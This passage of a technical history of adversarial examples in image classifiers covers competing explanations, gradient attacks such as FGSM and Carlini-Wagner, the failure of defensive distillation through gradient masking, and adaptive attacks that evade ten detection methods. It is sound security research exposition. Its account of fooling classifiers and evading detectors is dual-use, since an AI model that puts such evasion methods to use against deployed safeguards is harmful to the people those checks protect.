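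Early readers suggested other explanations. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, record David Choi's suggestion that the effect might be common to very high-dimensional spaces. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most points would be near some boundary between classes. The slides also point out that training only rewards correct labels on images like those in the training set, and that because these images are so far apart, nothing forces the network to behave smoothly around them.

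### The linear explanation

A year after the discovery, two members of the original group and a colleague at Google rejected the idea of pockets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Consider a linear classifier with weights w, and add a change η to its input x. The score becomes

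$$w\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\eta$$

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The score rises most if every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε, so η = ε sign(w). If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each change stays at ε.

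A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three values. If the average weight is 0.01 and each input changes by 0.007, the aligned changes add up to 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel out. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, and is about 388 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 0.03. A network can therefore tolerate heavy random noise and still fail after a much smaller change in the right direction.

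Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that designers make them nearly so because such networks are easier to train. If this is right, a straight-line approximation of the loss J around an image should be good enough for an attack:

$$J(x+\eta)\approx J(x)+\eta\cdot\nabla_x J(x)$$

The gradient ∇ₓJ plays the part of the weights, so the best change under the same limit is

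$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation per image, while L-BFGS needs many. With ε at 0.007, which changes each pixel by about one step of brightness, it changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to an ImageNet photograph.

On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25. A softmax classifier, which is a linear model with a softmax function on top, then misclassified 99.9% of the digits. A maxout network, a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes to the images were about four times as large as those Szegedy's group had needed. They are easy to see, but people can still read the digits. The method is fast, but it does not find the smallest change.

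The speed of the fast gradient sign method made it practical to train on adversarial examples. Szegedy's group had tried this with L-BFGS on a small network, but it took a great deal of computation. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new examples against the network throughout training and gave them the same weight in the loss as the originals. The maxout network's error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. The 17.9% is for the one-step attack used in training, so it gives little idea of how the network would do against a stronger one. When the network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

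The linear account also explains transfer better than the idea of pockets does. If an attack only has to push an image in roughly the right direction, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and models that have learned similar weights will share many of them. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the attack direction, it was misclassified over a long, unbroken stretch. They also compared the maxout network's mistakes with those of two simpler models. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which is far less linear, the figure was 54.3%. They accepted that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes.

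"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether the errors were quirks of individual networks that averaging would remove. An average of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, still misclassified 91.1% of examples made to fool it, and 87.9% of examples made to fool only one of the twelve.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin, of University College London, objected that the number of inputs cannot be the cause of adversarial images. Adding pixels to an image increases the change in the score, but it increases the score itself in the same proportion, and a change is large only relative to ordinary scores. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels on a side and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. The larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels, but fooling the classifier on 99% of images took a change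 of roughly 0.16 per pixel at either size.

They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is random noise on the left and either solid black or solid white on the right. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the gradient turns the right half grey and then the opposite colour, at which point the image belongs to the other class. On digits, too, the change that fools a linear classifier is visible and looks like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the change that fools GoogLeNet looks like fine noise.

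In Tanay and Griffin's explanation, real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A classifier must separate the classes on the sheet, but training hardly constrains the angle at which its boundary passes through the sheet. If the boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, it still separates the classes, but a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. In an example they calculated, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed only 0.2% of the labels.

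Tanay and Griffin blamed the strongest adversarial examples on overfitting, in which a classifier tilts its boundary to fit accidents of the training data, and recommended more regularisation. Szegedy's figures for linear classifiers partly support this. Going from the lightest to the heaviest penalty on the weights raised the average change needed to fool the classifier from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. The advice looks weaker for deep networks, since Goodfellow and colleagues had found that common regularisation methods gave no significant protection. Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later extended the idea to deep networks and conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

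The objections show that linearity and a large number of inputs are not enough to produce adversarial examples. They do not undermine the fast gradient sign method, because it works whenever the loss is approximately linear near the image, regardless of why the boundary lies where it does.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Both accounts treat adversarial examples as a defect of the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced them to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

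$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Some features may help a network classify unaltered images but be easy for an attacker to change. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a faint texture that predicts "cat" as readily as it uses ears. An attacker can then change the texture without changing the ears.

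To test whether adversarial changes are meaningless noise, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a trained network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for instance. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. If the changes were noise, it should have scored about 10%, the level of chance. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, it scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

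In a stricter version, all the images of one class received the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would get every ordinary test image wrong, but the new network classified 43.7% of them correctly. It must have learned from the adversarial changes, which contained patterns that also occur in real images of the labelled class. This also gives a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar data will pick up the same patterns. The type of network that learned best from the relabelled images was also the type most easily fooled by examples made for the original network.

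Ilyas and colleagues did not claim to have found the only cause. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Others questioned what the hidden features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they count as real features, since a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone if they are as useful as ordinary ones.

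### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found evidence for both sides. They repeated the relabelling experiment and got scores of 62.0% and 33.4%. When they used examples designed not to transfer, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, close to chance. They also made adversarial examples for one network and tested them on four copies trained from different random starts. They counted an example as a "bug", a blind spot of that one network, if it barely changed the copies' outputs. By their loosest cutoff, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks when each pixel could change by 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255. Very small changes often exploit accidents of one network, while larger ones mostly exploit patterns that many networks share, which may help explain why Szegedy's changes transferred so much better after his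 group enlarged them.

A newer explanation attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network layer represents more features than it has units. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if only a few are present at a time, but their directions must overlap. Each feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can nudge many unrelated features so that the overlaps add up, much as small pixel changes do in the linear account. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small artificial networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training and had to measure superposition indirectly.

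Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used superposition to predict when attacks transfer between networks. In artificial networks, 5% of attacks transferred when the training data left the networks free to arrange their features differently, and 98% did when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement. In image networks, the predictions were good only when the features were heavily compressed. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of an attack was 0.89 when ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, but 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them.

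In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) returned to a geometric explanation. For each class, they sampled images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. Most of these images look like noise to people. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class varied in about 20. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to nearly any image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Choi made a similar suggestion in 2014, to which this paper added measurements. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool. Even in the most robust networks, most regions still had far more dimensions than natural images do. The few that came close were the only ones that showed signs of matching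 human perception. The measurements describe where adversarial examples are but don't explain why training produces such regions.

More than twelve years after the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers still did not agree on what causes them. Salvatore and colleagues called their origins "mysterious", and Stevinson and colleagues described the field as having come to expect several causes.

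### Smallest change or greatest damage

Biggio's group and Szegedy's group found gradient attacks independently, and their experiments overlapped more than their subjects suggest. The 2013 paper on PDF detectors also included altered handwritten digits, which Biggio and Roli count as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers. But the two groups were solving different problems. Szegedy's group, which wanted to understand networks, minimised the distance d between the original image x and the altered image x′:

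$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ne f(x)$$

Biggio's group wanted to test security and, as with the PDF files, did as much damage as possible within a fixed limit. For several classes, with k the correct one and f_l the score for class l, Biggio and Roli write this as

$$\max_{x'}\ \Big(\max_{l\ne k} f_l(x')-f_k(x')\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x')\le d_{\max}$$

The smallest change that causes a misclassification moves an image just across the decision boundary, so it is a good measure of a network's sensitivity but not of its security. Because Szegedy's paper introduced most researchers to the subject, many assumed that an adversarial example should be as close to the original as possible. Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about evasion. Several groups proposed defences against minimally altered images, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated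 those defences with images that the networks misclassified with high confidence.

Biggio and Roli give an example from the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had to recognise 28 kinds of object. They added a defence that rejected any image whose features, as computed by a deep network, were too far from those of the training images. The defence worked against small changes to an image. With larger changes, a bottle of laundry detergent still looked like detergent to people, but its features became indistinguishable from those of a cup, so the defence did not reject it. Testing only the smallest successful change would have missed this failure.

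The fast gradient sign method combines the two approaches. It fixes a limit and raises the loss within it, as Biggio's group did, but keeps the premise that the limit should be small. Much of the later work on images did the same. In 2026 the most common test on CIFAR-10 still allowed changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. A shared limit makes defences easy to compare, but real attackers, such as spammers, don't have to obey it.

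## Defensive distillation and why it failed

In 2015 the few defences against adversarial images gave at best partial protection. That November, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a defence that seemed to do far better. It cut the success rate of a strong attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45% with almost no loss of accuracy. By the summer of 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, could fool the defended networks on every image they tried. The adversarial examples still existed, and the defence had only disabled the calculation that attackers used to find them.

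### Training on soft labels

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation as a way to compress networks. They trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large one produced, because those probabilities carry more information than the label alone. Given a badly written 7, the large network might put 60% on "7" and 40% on "1", and the small network can learn from this that the two digits look alike. Papernot's group wanted to make a network harder to fool rather than smaller, so they gave both networks the same design.

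The method depends on a number called the temperature, T, which divides the logits before they enter the softmax function:

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{l}e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

Here z_i is the logit for class i and F_i its probability. An ordinary network uses T = 1. A high temperature draws the probabilities together. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at T = 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

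1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at T, and keep its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother model, one whose output changes little when the input does. Ordinary labels push a network towards complete certainty, even about an 8 that looks partly like a 3, and soft labels relax that pressure. They also worked out the gradient of each probability with respect to the input x. Their result can be written as

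$$\nabla_x F_i=\frac{F_i}{T}\Big(\nabla_x z_i-\sum_l F_l\,\nabla_x z_l\Big)$$

If the logits stay fixed, raising T makes the network less sensitive to changes in its input, but the fourth step sets T back to 1. The group's intuition was that the weights would retain the lower sensitivity, though they said this needed further analysis. They also acknowledged that with perfect training the second network would reproduce the first, so the case for the defence rested on experiments.

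The experiments used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which several of the same researchers had helped devise. JSMA finds the pixels that would most raise the score of a chosen wrong class and lower the others, changes them by a large amount, and repeats. Each attempt could change at most 112 input values, about 14% of an MNIST image. The researchers took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

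| Temperature in training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature, and on CIFAR-10 it sometimes rose. The gradients that the attack relied on almost disappeared. At T = 100, their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with eight for the undistilled network. The group reported that gradients shrank by a factor of more than 10³⁰ and took this as evidence of a smoother model.

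At a temperature of 1, the second network still learned from the teacher's probabilities, but the attack worked about as well as before. Nearly all the apparent protection therefore came from the temperature rather than the soft labels.

Papernot and colleagues had tested only one attack, and they warned that others might still work. But they wrote that their defence "does not start an arms race", because it was not clear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test of the fast gradient sign method. When each MNIST pixel was changed by 0.3, distillation at temperature T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

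### Numbers too small to store

The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced the effect to the change of temperature in the last step. During training at T = 100, the logits are divided by 100 before they enter the softmax function, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large to still give confident answers. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for a distilled one. When the temperature goes back to 1, the softmax receives these large logits undivided.

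Suppose an ordinary network has two classes and the correct one leads by 5. The other class then gets a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. In the distilled network the lead is 500. The other class's probability is still 0.7% at T = 100, but at T = 1 it falls to e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The 32-bit numbers commonly used in deep learning, including in the 2015 experiments, cannot hold a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero.

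The gradient disappears with the probability. For two classes, with p₂ the probability of the wrong one, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla_x J=p_2\,(\nabla_x z_2-\nabla_x z_1)$$

When p₂ is 0.7%, the gradient is small but still points the right way, and the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of its entries. When p₂ is stored as zero, every entry is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. The tiny gradients reported in 2015 fit this account well, since 32-bit arithmetic loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸.

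Scaling up a network's logits doesn't make it harder to fool. The network labels an image with the class that has the largest logit, and multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest. Two networks that differ only in this scaling give every image the same label, so they have the same adversarial examples. But an attacker who follows the gradient of the loss may find those examples in one network and miss them in the other.

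This is a case of gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot and McDaniel wrote with Ian Goodfellow and others. Biggio's group had met a similar obstacle in 2013 with small neural networks. The 2016 paper showed that attackers could get around the masking in defensive distillation without repairing the gradients. The fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to distilled MNIST networks, but examples made on an undistilled substitute fooled them at all three temperatures tested. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that attackers can use transfer to evade a defence that makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't correct the model's wrong predictions.

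### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner first broke the defence by repairing JSMA. They divided the logits by T before the softmax function, which restored the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing which pixels to change. At T = 100, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They noted that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

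A month later they released a more general attack, which became a standard test for defences. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, started from the method of Szegedy's group, which minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for not yet having the desired label. They compared seven formulas for the penalty. Two of these were identical except that one used probabilities and the other used logits. In an early version of the paper, the one with probabilities succeeded on 78% of 1,000 test cases and the one with logits on all of them. They settled on

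$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where Z_i is the logit for class i and t is the class the attacker wants. With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the target class trails the leader, and it reaches zero when the target catches up. Its gradient is a difference between two logit gradients, with no tiny probability multiplying it, so a gap of 500 is no harder to follow than a gap of 5. The usual loss has a further drawback. It goes on rewarding larger changes after the label has switched, which carries the search far from the original image. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, for an attacker who wants a confident mistake.

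The full problem for the L2 distance is

$$\min_w\ \Big\lVert\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)-x\Big\rVert_2^2+c\,f\Big(\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)\Big)$$

The altered image is ½(tanh w + 1). Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any w, so the search never has to clip pixel values. The attack looks for a small value of c that still produces the wrong label.

Carlini and Wagner built two more, similar attacks. The L0 attack changes as few pixels as possible. It runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixels that contributed least, and repeats until the L2 attack no longer works. The L-infinity attack keeps the largest change to any pixel small. It penalises only changes above a limit, and lowers the limit by a tenth each time all the changes stay within it.

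All three attacks made the networks give every test image a chosen wrong label, with or without distillation. The table gives the average size of the change to the image for distilled networks trained at T = 100 and for ordinary networks.

| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
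| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation made the attacker's job slightly harder. The biggest effect was on CIFAR-10, where attacks needed nearly twice the L2 change, but even that was only a few brightness levels per pixel. The temperature made no difference. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between the temperature and the size of the change needed. Over the same range, the success rate of JSMA had fallen from 91% to 0.5%.

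Carlini and Wagner also fooled distilled networks with adversarial examples made on an ordinary network. Their attack used a parameter, κ, to set how confidently the ordinary network had to misclassify each example. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all the examples transferred once κ reached about 20. For nearly all of them to transfer to a distilled network, κ had to be 40.

Dividing the logits by T was enough to make Szegedy's L-BFGS attack work again, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and they could not explain why. The early version of their paper reported that the direction chosen by this method was often ten standard deviations better than a random direction on ordinary networks, but only one standard deviation better on a distilled network. The gradient at the original image was evidently a poor guide even when the computer could calculate it. The other attacks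 may have succeeded because a method that takes many steps can correct a bad start, while the fast gradient sign method takes only one step.

### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

If an attack changes the network's label for an image by altering ten pixels, the network's robustness at that image is at most ten pixels. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, and a better attack can only lower it. A lower bound requires a proof that no smaller change works. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that such proofs were much harder to obtain and had so far relied on approximations. A failed attack gives no bound, because it may have missed adversarial examples.

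Papernot's group estimated robustness using their own attack, JSMA, as the average share of input values it changed when aiming for the easiest wrong class. They reported that distillation raised this share on MNIST from 1.55% to about 14%. But JSMA was set to stop at 14.3%, so the higher figure probably reflects little more than that limit. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to change an average of ten pixels, or 1.3% of the image, to fool a distilled network when it could choose the easiest wrong class.

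Carlini and Wagner advised defenders to test a new defence directly with a strong attack, and to show that high-confidence examples made on an undefended model do not transfer to the defended one. In an earlier paper, they had also asked defenders to find out why an attack fails, since the reason may be superficial. It was superficial for defensive distillation, where most of the fix to the attack was to divide the logits by 100.

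Another way to avoid being misled by masked gradients is to not use gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced an attack that uses only the model's final label. It starts from an image that the model gets wrong, such as random noise, and takes small random steps that bring it closer to the original picture. It keeps only the steps that leave the label wrong, so it moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers. On undefended networks, the changes it found were about as small as those found by the best gradient attacks. It also broke defensive distillation, and Brendel and colleagues concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness.

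### The revised defence of 2017

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged that attackers could evade their original method, and named gradient masking and transfer as its two failures. Their new version kept the temperature at 1 throughout, which removed the cause of the oversized logits.

It also changed what the second network learned. The teacher classified each training image 20 times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and the spread of the resulting logits measured its uncertainty. The second network had an extra "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. Each soft label split its probability between the correct class and the outlier class, with more going to the outlier class when the teacher was less certain. An image with half the maximum uncertainty, for example, had a label of 55% for the correct class and 45% for "outlier".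 An extra term in the loss was meant to protect against very small changes.

Papernot and McDaniel tested this version only on MNIST, where it reduced accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28%. An undefended network misclassified more than 90% of adversarial examples from each of three attacks. The defended network correctly labelled or rejected a large share of those from JSMA and the fast gradient method when the L2 size of the change was below 4. Examples from the optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work were still misclassified at some settings of κ. Papernot and McDaniel also checked for gradient masking by making examples on substitute networks, with and without the defence. These fooled the defended network about as often as direct attacks did, which suggests that the defence no longer relied merely on masking gradients. They called the evaluation preliminary. The outlier class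 also made the method partly a detector of adversarial examples, and several other groups were trying detection in 2017.

### High temperatures after distillation

Oversized logits continued to mislead people who tested defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019 whose gradients were zero at almost every pixel. Simply dividing its logits by a constant made a standard gradient attack much more successful. They noted that even the Carlini-Wagner formula depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme enough scale could in principle cause trouble there too. Their replacement divides one gap between logits by another:

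$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both gaps by 100, so their ratio is unchanged.

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained networks at high temperatures and tested them at 1, as in defensive distillation, but without a teacher. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks by repeatedly following the gradient of the usual loss, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Under this attack, accuracy was 0% for the network trained at a temperature of 1 and 94.29% for the one trained at 100. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack with the same limit, the accuracies were 19.19% and 37.32%.

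Xuan and colleagues argue that testing at a temperature of 1 does not weaken the attack's gradients. But training at 100 and testing at 1 produced oversized logits in 2016, and gradient masking would explain the large gap between the two attacks. Both attacks had the same limit, so the network's true accuracy against an attacker who could use either is at most 37.32%.

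## Ten methods for detecting adversarial examples

At the start of 2017, nobody had a reliable way to make a network label adversarial images correctly, so several groups tried to detect them instead. This looked easier because a detector only has to decide whether someone has tampered with an image, and the system can then refuse to classify it.

Refusing to classify an adversarial example is often good enough. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) suggested that a partly automated machine could hand control to a person and warn them that someone might be manipulating it. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), who had earlier evolved malicious PDF files to evade detectors, wanted to build a detector for images. They pointed out that an online service could use one to identify and exclude malicious clients. An attacker may need many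 failed attempts to find one image that works, so a service that detects those attempts can block the attacker before one succeeds.

Detection depends on adversarial images differing from natural ones in some way that an attacker cannot avoid. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject and evaded all of them.

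### Three attackers and one combined model

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. An unaware attacker does not know there is a detector and runs the Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier. A fully informed attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and looks for an image that fools both. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters, and so has to work from a surrogate trained on other data. If the unaware attacker succeeds, there is no need to try the others, and a detector that withstands the fully informed attacker will also withstand the partly informed one.

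An attack designed around a particular defence is an adaptive attack. To build one, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and detector as a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". Let Z_1 to Z_N be the logits of the N ordinary classes, and let D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. The combined model G has the scores

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_i(x) & i\le N\\ (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_j(x) & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

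If the largest ordinary logit is 10, the "adversarial" class scores 12 and wins when D is 0.2, but scores 7 and loses when D is −0.3. The attacker runs the usual attack on G with an ordinary class as the target, and any image that G assigns to that class has fooled both the classifier and the detector.

The exact form of G matters because the attack has to balance keeping the change small against getting a wrong label. If the extra score varied over a much wider range than the others, no setting would balance these two goals. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to write the attacker's goal often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

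### Second classifiers

Three of the ten methods train a neural network to recognise adversarial images. Metzen and colleagues, at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, did it in four steps:

1. Train an image classifier in the usual way and freeze its weights.
2. Use an existing attack to make an adversarial version of every training image.
3. Attach a small network to one of the classifier's inner layers.
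4. Train the small network to output 0 for the original images and 1 for the adversarial ones.

When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector for CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of examples from two weak attacks, the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of adversarial examples (the true positive rate) and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images (the false positive rate).

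Because attacks are rare, a false positive rate of 28% means that almost all of the detector's alarms are false. If a service receives a million images and 100 of them are adversarial, the detector catches 81 of the 100. It also flags 28% of the other 999,900, which is about 280,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 3,500 is real. Even a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

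The fully informed attacker defeated this detector completely, with changes that were still invisible. Metzen and colleagues had anticipated an attack that follows the gradients of the classifier and the detector together, and proposed training the detector against it. By Carlini and Wagner's description, their copy had only the simpler four-step training above, so their result does not establish how well the hardened version would have resisted the attack.

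The other two methods in this group examine the image itself. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues retrained the whole classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, which Carlini and Wagner call adversarial retraining. Zhitao Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones. On MNIST, both methods caught about 98% of the unaware attacker's examples, but the fully informed attacker succeeded every time. On CIFAR-10, they could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of natural images. An attack that can fool one network can usually fool a second, and Carlini and Wagner ranked detectors based on a second network as the least effective.

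### The blank borders of MNIST

Three more methods use principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Any image can be written as a list of numbers, one for each direction, or component. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 784 components, and the last ones account for almost none of the variation.

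Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, suspected that adversarial changes show up in these late components. Their detector measures how much of each component an image contains and divides each amount by its typical size in the training data, a step called whitening. It then measures the spread of the late amounts, starting from the 700th for MNIST, and flags the image if that spread is abnormal.

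On MNIST, the spread for every image made with the fast gradient sign method was more than ten billion standard deviations from the average for natural images. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to make adversarial images with a normal spread. Their search found none for MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the MNIST effect and looked for its cause. The digits are centred, so the border pixels are nearly always completely black. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. A typical attack changes pixels throughout the image and leaves the border very slightly grey. Whitening then divides this small change by a number close to zero, which probably explains the ten billion standard deviations.

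The detector relied on a quirk of MNIST, the blank border around each digit, and an attacker can evade it by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where images fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. They also evaded the detector with an attack that changed only the early principal components. Hendrycks and Gimpel's failure to find adversarial examples that evaded the detector had therefore shown only that their search method did not work. A mimicry test had similarly made a PDF detector look secure in 2013.

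Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues went further and discarded the late components, so an attacker could not use them. Keeping only the first 25 made a simple MNIST network nearly three times as hard to fool. But this network was unusually weak to begin with. Even without a defence, a convolutional network, the standard design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool.

Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied the same analysis to the classifier's inner layers and passed the results through a chain of simple classifiers, any of which could reject the image. In their own tests with Szegedy's L-BFGS attack, the first classifier in the chain caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, the first classifier caught 62% of adversarial images but also wrongly flagged 37% of natural ones. The whole chain wrongly flagged 92% of natural images on MNIST and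 98% on CIFAR-10.

### Comparing images with the training data

Reuben Feinman and colleagues used a statistical method called kernel density estimation. It rests on the idea that the last hidden layer of a network represents what an object is, not its exact pixels. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the network labels it "dog", its values in that layer may still be unlike those of real dogs. For an image x that the network labels t, the detector computes

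$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here X_t is the set of training images of class t, h gives the values in the last hidden layer, and σ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The detector flags x if the result is below a threshold, meaning that x has few close neighbours in its supposed class.

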